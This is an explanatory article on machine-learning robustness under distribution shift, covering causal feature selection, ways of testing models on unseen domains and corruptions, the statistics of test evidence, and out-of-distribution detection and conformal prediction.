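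In *When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 conference version of this work, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report average accuracies for neural networks trained in three ways. ERM scored 83.7% in the old domains and 80.9% in the new ones, Group DRO scored 82.5% and 79.6%, and IRM scored 67.7% and 65.5%. IRM had the smallest shift gap, at −2.2 points against −2.8 for the other two, but it was already 16 points less accurate than ERM in the old domains and was about 15 points behind in the new ones. Its problem on these tasks was therefore mostly low accuracy in both old and new domains, which may come from discarding useful information or from difficult training, and needn't involve confounding.

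### Where causal knowledge has helped

Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on those who advocate causal methods, but they point to cases where such methods look promising. In one, researchers in the 1990s used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. Sending them home because a model predicted low risk would have deprived them of the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

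Keeping only the causes would not solve this problem, because asthma is itself a cause of the patient's risk, both directly and through the treatment it triggers. A reliable predictor also has to represent the treatment, so that it can estimate the patient's risk without treatment.

A second case involves intensive-care records from a hospital that changed its computer system in 2008. Models trained on raw measurements from earlier years became much less accurate after the change, but models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity. Grouping helped because the new system changed how the hospital recorded patients' condition, not the condition itself. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) on photographs of wild animals, so their findings on data in tables may not extend to images.

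*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent positive result on tabular data. Its system automates feature engineering by building new columns from existing ones, for example by dividing one by another. It first estimates a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three agents trained by reinforcement learning then choose a group of features, an operation and, if needed, a second group to combine with the first. Their reward is the improvement in accuracy on held-out data, and it is larger when the new columns draw on likely causes, though the system can still use any feature.

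Malarkkan and colleagues tested it on American census data, using boosted trees to make the final predictions. They compared it with the raw features and with GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The first number is for the old domain and the second is for the new one.

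| Task and shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE had the highest score in all three new domains, and its losses were smaller than those of the raw features. Adding GRFG's new columns gave worse results than adding none. CAFE's results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, although both studies predict income from census data. Nastl and Hardt compared a model that had every feature with models without most of them, whereas CAFE keeps every feature available and favours likely causes.

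### Did the tests favour CAFE?

Some causal predictors did better on real data. In one set of experiments, Malarkkan and colleagues added random noise to the features while keeping the relationship between the outcome and its causes approximately unchanged. This is close to the condition under which causal predictors should, in theory, stay stable. At the highest noise level, the performance of their causal method, CAFE, fell by 22.1%, compared with 58.7% for GRFG. Such a test can show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but not how often they hold.

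The census shifts were not designed this way, so they are better evidence. But there were only three, and the boosted trees ran with default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each method. Careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between CAFE and the raw features.

It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from causal information. CAFE penalises long and complicated formulas, and simpler columns may be less sensitive to noise whether or not they involve causes. Malarkkan and colleagues compared the causal groups with random groups of the same size. Causal grouping improved performance by 5% to 12%, and grouping by correlation improved it by 2% to 6%. This is good evidence that the estimated graph contains useful information, but it concerns how good the features are in general, not specifically how robust they are to new domains.

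The researchers also ran two tests that deliberately violated the assumptions. In the first, they hid true causes from CAFE. Its advantage over GRFG was 4.3% with one cause hidden and fell to 1.2% with three hidden. In the second, they changed the relationship between the outcome and its causes. CAFE kept its advantage in robustness after small and moderate changes but lost it after the largest. The benefit shrank as the assumptions became less accurate, as the theory would predict.

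### When each kind of predictor should win

A predictor that uses all the features should usually do better than one that uses only the known causes when the new domain is a similar society or institution, such as a neighbouring state or the next year's survey. In such domains, the links between the outcome and its effects tend to weaken but not reverse, and features with no causal role can act as proxies for unrecorded causes. The advantage can be large when the known causes leave out much of what influences the outcome, as in the income task.

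A causal predictor is more likely to do better when someone is likely to change the effects or stand-ins. For example, a hospital may replace its record system, or people may alter a feature after learning that a benefit office uses it. The predictor also needs most of the important causes among its inputs, enough training examples across their range, and an outcome that comes about in the same way where the model is trained and where it is used. If the predictions will change how people are treated, as with the asthma patients, the model must include the treatment too.

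The choice of predictor depends on how often severe changes occur as well as how bad they are. In the linear example, suppose the noise in the effect has variance 1 in most domains and 9 in the rest. The predictor that uses the effect has a lower average error than the causal predictor as long as fewer than a quarter of domains are noisy. It then suits someone who can tolerate a few bad domains, but the causal predictor is better for someone who must avoid failure in every domain.

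If it is mainly hidden confounders that change, neither dropping the features that aren't causes nor pooling everything is reliable. Features that track the confounder should help if they still track it in the new domain. When causal knowledge is plausible but incomplete, CAFE's results support using it to decide which features to build and trust most, while keeping the others available.

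## How is robustness to unseen conditions tested?

Researchers test robustness by measuring accuracy on data from domains they kept out of training, or by changing familiar inputs in known ways. They also run systems in simulated scenes, and can sometimes prove that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. None of these methods fully covers conditions that nobody has thought of. Even thousands of successful trials are weak evidence about how a system will perform in a new place if they come from only a few places.

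### Holding out whole domains

Suppose a team has tissue images from twelve hospitals and wants a tumour classifier that works at others. A sound procedure, close to the one behind the WILDS benchmark, has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as a domain. Here it is a hospital, because the classifier will move to new hospitals.
2. Assign whole hospitals to each purpose, for example six for training, two for validation and four for the final test.
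3. Train many candidate networks on the first six, and choose the one that does best at the two validation hospitals.
4. Make no further changes, and run the chosen network once at the four test hospitals.
5. Train a comparison network that also gets some data from the test hospitals, and test it on the rest of their data. If it does just as badly, the new hospitals are simply harder.
6. Report the accuracy at each test hospital, along with the average and the lowest.

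If the four accuracies are 94%, 92%, 91% and 71%, the average is 87%, which hides the failure at the last hospital.

The second step matters because a random split would put images from the same hospital in both training and test data. A network could then score well by using features that reveal which hospital an image came from. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) measures how much information could leak this way. In the American health surveys it covers, outcomes within the same sampling cluster had a correlation of only 0.002 to 0.012, so little information could leak, but hospitals can differ from one another much more than those clusters did.

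Researchers disagree about which data to use when choosing between trained networks. Koh and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy in separate validation domains worked at least as well as choosing by accuracy in the training domains, but the DomainBed study found that it worked less well on its own datasets.

The table shows results for ordinary training on five of the ten WILDS datasets. The last two rows compare average performance with performance on a group where the networks do poorly, and the other rows compare performance with and without the shift.

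| Task | Comparison | New domains or worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Animals photographed by new cameras (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in new countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Toxic comments, average and worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Star ratings, average and 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% |

Shifts can also combine. In the satellite images, the differences between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested on later years as well.

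*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on held-out domains in 15 tabular tasks. The shift gaps of well-tuned boosted trees ranged from −1.3 points for predicting income in a new region to −34.5 for predicting pupils' answers at new schools. The gap tended to be larger where label frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. A change in label frequency can produce a gap by itself. If the answer is "yes" for 80% of people in the old domain and 60% in the new one, a model that always answers "yes" loses 20 points of accuracy, even though it has learned no relationship between the inputs and the answer.

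Neither benchmark shows how often a change of domain lowers accuracy, because both sets of researchers chose datasets on which it fell. Koh and colleagues left out a driving dataset on which networks identified the types of object present about equally well in different weather, times and places. They also left out records of New York police stops, on which predictions of who carried a weapon were much less accurate for some racial groups and places. Training specifically on those groups did not help, so distribution shift was not the cause.

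### Controlled corruptions

Another approach is to damage familiar test images in controlled ways. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's images at five strengths each. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same object and label, so differences in content can't explain a loss of accuracy.

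Some corruptions do more damage than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same strengths).

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But it also made fewer errors on clean images, so a relative version of the measure subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted images. Suppose a corruption raises an old network's error rate from 40% to 70% and a new network's from 20% to 55%. The new network's corruption error is 55/70, or 79%, but its relative corruption error is 35/30, or 117%, because its error rate rose more. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no progress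 from AlexNet to ResNet.

ImageNet-C tests robustness to unseen conditions only if the network did not train on similar images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions, but training sets collected from the web usually contain blurred and compressed images anyway. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six more unusual distortions. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of smaller images, and another covers it with stickers.

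Li and colleagues tested 58 image models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes. The best models did about as well as the best person on three distortions and much better on the other three. Since these distortions are unlikely to occur in web data, the results are good evidence that leading models can handle some kinds of image damage they were not trained on.

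The same study shows how easily training on the distortions can spoil such a test. Li and colleagues trained one network on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled pictures and from 24.6% to 67.4% on those with stickers. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the network had become robust in general.

Testers can guard against this by holding out whole kinds of corruption from training. *BIRD* (2025) uses 15 kinds in training and four others in testing, though one of the four is Gaussian blur and the training set includes several other blurs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes a later collection with ten new kinds, made after researchers found that networks could overfit to particular corruptions.

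A model that does well on corrupted photographs may not do well on data from a new hospital or country. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Corruption tests are most useful when the expected problem is poor image quality, for example from a dirty lens.

### Changing one factor

Testing a model on data from a hospital excluded from training can show that accuracy falls, but not which cue caused the problem. Counterfactual tests help find the cue by changing one factor and keeping the rest of the input the same. A tester might replace "Christian" with "Muslim" in an online comment and check whether a classifier gives it the same toxicity rating. In other tests, the change should affect the answer. The robot that kept reaching for the soup when told to pick up the tomato sauce failed a test of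 this kind.

It is important to count changed answers as well as measure accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers can offset each other. Suppose a tester replaces the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs, and a classifier goes from right to wrong on 80 and from wrong to right on 60. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but replacing the backgrounds changed at least 14% of the answers.

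Hendrycks and Dietterich use a similar measure for short sequences of nearly identical images. Their flip probability is the share of steps from one image to the next at which the predicted class changes. It requires no labels, but a network that predicts the same class for every image gets a perfect score, so testers need to measure accuracy too.

An edit may change more than the tester intended. If someone pastes a cow onto a photo of a beach, the classifier may react to the unnatural outline instead of the sand. Pasting the same cow onto a different pasture controls for this. If accuracy falls by 3 points with the new pasture and 20 with the beach, about 17 points of the drop are due to the type of background. Some factors are also hard to change alone. For example, raising only the age in a patient's medical record may describe a person who could hardly exist. These tests can also find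 only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator can randomly choose the weather, lighting and positions of objects, then run the system in the resulting scene. Testers can try thousands of rare or dangerous scenes and replay a failure with one detail changed. Unlike a fixed set of images, simulation also lets a robot's actions affect what it sees next.

The average result depends on how often the simulator draws each condition. Suppose an inspection drone fails on 4% of foggy flights and 0.1% of clear ones. If half the simulated flights are foggy, the overall failure rate is 2.05%. If only 1% of real flights are foggy, the real rate is

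0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.14%.

Including extra foggy examples in a test set is a sensible way to study fog, but testers then need to report results for each condition separately or weight them by how common each condition really is.

Testers can also keep a range of simulator settings out of training, instead of drawing scenes at random. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that predict the results of engineering simulations, such as the strain in rolled metal. It defines easy, medium and hard shifts, and estimates the distance between simulation results from the training settings and the held-out settings on a scale from 0 to 2. The distance was 0.42 for the hard shift in electric motors and 1.47 for the easy shift in rolled metal, so the labels can't be used to compare shifts between tasks.

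A system can pass in simulation and fail in reality because the simulator leaves out something important, such as dirt on the camera. Testers can check for this by running some of the same scenes in the real world. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining evidence from cheap tests and more realistic ones throughout the development of military systems. But even if the simulator matches reality on safe scenes, it may still be wrong about scenes too dangerous to stage.

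### Proof over a bounded set of inputs

Formal verification tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a defined set, such as all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 1%. Testing individual images can't prove this because the set contains far too many to try them all.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero:

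h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network outputs "tumour" if h₁ − h₂ is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, the difference is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If each input can vary by up to 0.05, h₁ is at least 1.10 and h₂ is at most 0.90. The difference is therefore at least 0.20, so the network outputs "tumour" for every input in this set.

If each input can vary by 0.1, the same method gives a minimum of 1.0 for h₁ and a maximum of 1.0 for h₂. These bounds allow a difference of zero, so the proof fails. The actual difference here equals 2x₂ and never falls below 0.2. The method misses this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they can't reach their worst values at the same time. More exact methods account for this dependence, but they can become very slow because 1,000 ReLU units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

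A proof of this kind shows only that the network's answer stays the same across the stated set of inputs, and that answer may be wrong. Testers can write a formula for a small change in brightness, but nobody has one for every image that a new hospital might produce. Verification therefore best suits narrow requirements, such as that a controller never exceed a speed limit for any sensor reading within a given range.

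### How much is a successful test worth?

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a network completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1%. The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of use.

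Now suppose the test consists of 3,000 images, with 600 from each of five sites. Images from one site share a scanner and a laboratory, so their results tend to agree. The within-site correlation ρ is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between sites. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this correlation inflates the variance of an estimated success rate by a factor called the design effect. With m images per site, it is

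1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.1 = 60.9. The 3,000 images then provide only as much information as about 49 independent ones (3,000/60.9), so a confidence interval should be nearly eight times as wide as one calculated by assuming the images are independent.

Collecting more images at the same five sites hardly helps, because the full set can never carry more information than 5/ρ, or 50, independent images. A set of 3,000 images from 300 sites, with ten from each, would carry about as much information as 1,580 independent images.

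The figure of 49 is right for the precision of an average, but not for every calculation. In the formula for a test with no failures, it gives an upper bound of about 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that such substitutions are only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each site has its own failure rate. With the same correlation and no failures at any of the five sites, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the average failure rate. This is below 6% but still about 16 times the 0.1% obtained by treating all 3,000 images as independent.

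*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives another example of how a dataset's effective size depends on what is being estimated. The same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

A hospital that is thinking of buying the system cares less about the average than about whether it will work there. Suppose a site passes if accuracy is above some agreed level, and all five sites pass. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a new site fails is

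1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

More images from those sites would not lower this figure. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 sites, all of which must pass. The number of distinct conditions in a test therefore usually matters more than the number of trials. The sites must also be a random sample of those where the system will be used. If only well-equipped hospitals volunteer, even 59 successes could make the system look more reliable than it is.

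The worst site's score may be low partly by chance. If a classifier is right 90% of the time at each of 20 hospitals and is tested on 100 images from each, its lowest score will typically be about 84%. Testers should give a confidence interval for each site, and can retest the worst one with new data.

### How good scores mislead

A test domain stops being unseen once researchers use it to choose a network. Scores in the WILDS hospital test averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the best of 20 repeat runs would score about 82% if the results follow a bell curve. The network from that run may really be better at the test hospital, but if researchers choose it for that score, much of its advantage may disappear at the next hospital. Koh and colleagues warn about this because the dataset has only one test hospital.

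A method can also shrink the shift gap without improving accuracy in new domains. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods and found that those designed for robustness tended to do this by lowering accuracy in the old domains. Readers can detect this if a paper reports both accuracies.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on some groups of people, so developers who look only at the average have little reason to train for those groups. On the toxic comment task in WILDS, training that focused on the worst-performing group raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

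Benchmark questions can also end up in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers trained one copy on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks repeated three times. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3%. On one mathematics benchmark, the second copy scored 44.5%, while a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%. Keeping the test questions secret reduces this problem.

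### Safety levels and unfamiliar conditions

Safety engineers use integrity levels, which correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives approximate rates of one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical aviation software that has a target, and one in a billion hours for the most critical. The strictest level for cars is about one in a hundred million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours (34,000 years) of independent testing, even with no failures.

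Lohn notes that image classifiers were far from such levels even on familiar data. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, limiting failures to one in a thousand hours requires an accuracy of 99.999997%. This comparison is deliberately simple. The targets apply to whole systems, which Lohn notes can be more reliable than their parts if they have independent backups. Consecutive video frames also give a system several chances to correct a mistake.

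In unfamiliar conditions, a system that can safely stop may only need to notice that something is wrong. But a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger still has to steer, so certifiers need to know how well it performs in those conditions. Lohn suggests sorting conditions into levels, from in-distribution to very far out-of-distribution, then estimating how common each level is and setting a required performance for it.

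The overall failure rate is then the average of the failure rates at each level, weighted by how common each level is. Suppose 99% of inputs are familiar and fail 0.1% of the time, 0.9% are slightly unfamiliar and fail 2% of the time, and 0.1% are very unfamiliar and fail 30% of the time. The overall rate is about 0.15%. If very unfamiliar inputs make up 1% instead, and familiar ones 98.1%, it rises to about 0.42%. The share of very unfamiliar inputs can therefore have a large effect on the result, even though it is the least known number in the calculation.

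Lohn also argues that networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. In tests of five networks on 1,000 images with ten kinds of damage, accuracy usually declined gradually as the damage increased. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. A speech recogniser made about as many errors as people did on Indian accents (22.9% of words against 22.2%), but nearly twice as many on noisy recordings (21.6% against 11.8%).

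These results support the view that performance declines gradually as input quality worsens, but they don't show that it does so when a spurious correlation reverses, as it did with the coloured digits. Those digits would have counted as familiar under levels based on how unusual an input looks, so certifiers would also have to ask which relationships in the data might change.

### Choosing tests for the unforeseen

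Developers cannot randomly sample conditions they have not foreseen, but they can partly address this by training a system on data up to some year and testing it on later data. WILDS, for example, uses satellite images from before 2013 for training and images from after 2015 for testing. This exposes the system to changes that its training data could not have included, although future changes may be different.

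Records of use can also show roughly how often new conditions arise. Suppose a team records the main condition on each of 1,000 days, and 20 conditions occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 20/1,000, or 2%, of future days will have a condition not yet recorded. This estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, and it doesn't predict how the system will behave on those days.

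By 2026, some researchers were searching for difficult tests instead of relying on fixed ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find a region to remove from each of 40 datasets so that models would do badly there. On these tests, a model built from smooth curves lost significantly less accuracy than boosted trees. Such a search can reveal weaknesses that a random test would miss, but the failure rate it finds doesn't predict how often a model will fail in use.

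Older tests remain common. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out the strongest corruptions because they often hide the object. Reporting is uneven. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a developer's published results that don't let readers calculate the failure rate per response, the figure that matters to users.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, cited by Setinek and colleagues, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. It doesn't specify which conditions to test, so developers and regulators have to choose them. Many safety cases therefore limit use to a stated set of conditions, known as the operational design domain. A delivery robot, for example, might be approved only for dry pavements in daylight. This makes the test distribution much easier to define, but the robot or its operator must then recognise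 when conditions no longer meet those limits, such as when it starts to rain.

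## Can a system tell when it has left its training conditions?

A delivery robot can detect rain with a rain sensor, but many other changes have no sensor of their own, such as a hospital's new scanner, an animal missing from the training data or an odd camera angle. Researchers hope to detect such changes from signals inside the network, so that the system can stop or call for help. These signals carry information, but they miss many unfamiliar inputs. A network can also be confidently wrong, as an experimental US Air Force target classifier was.

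### How the main detectors work

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), with the sum running over all classes j.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low. With logits of 5, 1 and 0, the highest probability is about 98%, so the detector raises no alarm.

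Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this detector ignores the logits' overall level. The energy score takes that level into account. Apart from its sign, it is log Σ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the logit for class j, and a low value of this expression suggests an unfamiliar input. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give 5.0, while logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same probabilities but a value of 1.0.

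Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers that represents each input in the layer before the logits. They measure the distance from these features to the average features of the nearest class. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much familiar inputs vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 counts as four standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but as only one where the standard deviation is 2.

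An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If two networks both give a tissue patch a 50% chance of containing tumour, both predictions indicate that the patch is ambiguous. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Disagreement tends to rise in new conditions. For example, the near-identical ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed far more often about ObjectNet's images than about ordinary ones.

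A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, without using the labels. An input with a low estimated density counts as unfamiliar.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC involves no alarm threshold, but as Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, a system in use has to make a yes-or-no decision. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through.

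### Confidence under shift

A network's confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data. Along a straight path away from the data, the logits of a ReLU network eventually change linearly with distance, so the gap between the top two classes usually keeps growing. If the gap grows by 1 for each unit of distance, a two-class network's confidence is 88% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant slows this rise but doesn't prevent it.

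The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Kang and colleagues often saw the predictions of image networks drift towards a cautious, constant guess instead. The problem is more pressing for inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings. One remedy is to add an extra class to the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a ReLU network with a suitable extra class gives that class a higher probability than the original ones when inputs are far from the training data.

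Smaller shifts affect calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a network is 95% confident on 600 images and right on 90% of them, and 70% confident on 400 others and right on 60% of those, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

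Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, divides the logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this and other methods on corrupted images like those in ImageNet-C. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortions, but its calibration error rose significantly under stronger ones.

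Ensembles of ten networks performed best under the larger shifts, though five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones at medium and high levels of shift, so the benefit did not come from size alone. In a simpler test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still assigned high confidence to their predictions on images that weren't digits.

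### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that minor improvements cannot fix these detectors. A low highest probability means the network does not strongly favor any of its known labels. A large feature distance means the input produced unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn how the distributions differ.

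In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because the features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples of both and the features from four networks trained on ImageNet. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, though a non-linear classifier might reduce it somewhat.

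Even when a network's features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, that information may be hard to find. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them without knowing which kind of unfamiliar images the system would encounter.

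A network can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones, so its uncertainty is an unreliable sign that it has left its training conditions. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a network unsure of the label even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty methods could tell these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 models, detectors based on the logits also missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. One language model was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but a detector based on its uncertainty missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

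### Can the usual improvements fix this?

One way to improve detection is to train the network with examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. It improved detection on most tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which the network should still have recognised.

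Performance improves only slowly as models and their training data grow. Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data had more than 5% irreducible error in the hardest ImageNet comparison.

Density models have a different flaw. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model raises its alarm equally for −2 and +2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its centre far to the left treats every larger number as less familiar, and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

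Their case against ensembles is weaker. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty about a network's weights disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrate this by training a single linear layer on fixed features, where enough data does determine the weights. But a large network can have many settings of its weights that fit all the familiar data and still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The ImageNet networks that disagreed so often about ObjectNet had each trained on more than a million images.

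The experiments are stronger evidence against expecting detectors to work in every case than against using them at all. A detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar images may be worth having as one safeguard among several, but it is not enough reason on its own to trust a system.

### Catching errors instead

A detector may not need to recognise unfamiliarity, because the harm comes from wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that a monitor should reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, wherever the input comes from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs it gets right:

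{x : f(x) = the true label of x}.

In one of their examples, brightening small photographs lowers a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If a system receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject every brightened photograph, including the 804 that the network classified correctly. It would accept every original, including the 63 that the network got wrong, and so miss about a quarter of the network's 259 errors.

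Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and tested it on 27 collections of them, with two networks for each. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the networks' errors. It did worse when the classes were familiar but the images had changed. The researchers also found that the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors.

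This change of aim addresses part of the criticism by Li and colleagues. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, uncertainty about the label is a good reason to ask a person, even though the photograph is familiar. But if the network receives an unfamiliar input, such as a dog, and confidently calls it a cat, checking for low confidence will not catch the error.

For a system that guides aircraft landings by camera, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking inside the network for the features that the output normally relies on. If they are absent, the system would discard the prediction, even when the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This could catch a high-confidence prediction based on too little evidence. It may not help when the usual features are present but misleading.

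### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled examples that the network did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th score.
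3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patch with a 98% probability of tumour gets one label, and a patch with 60% gets both. A set with several labels can serve as a request for help.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff. This holds even for a bad network, although a bad network produces larger sets.

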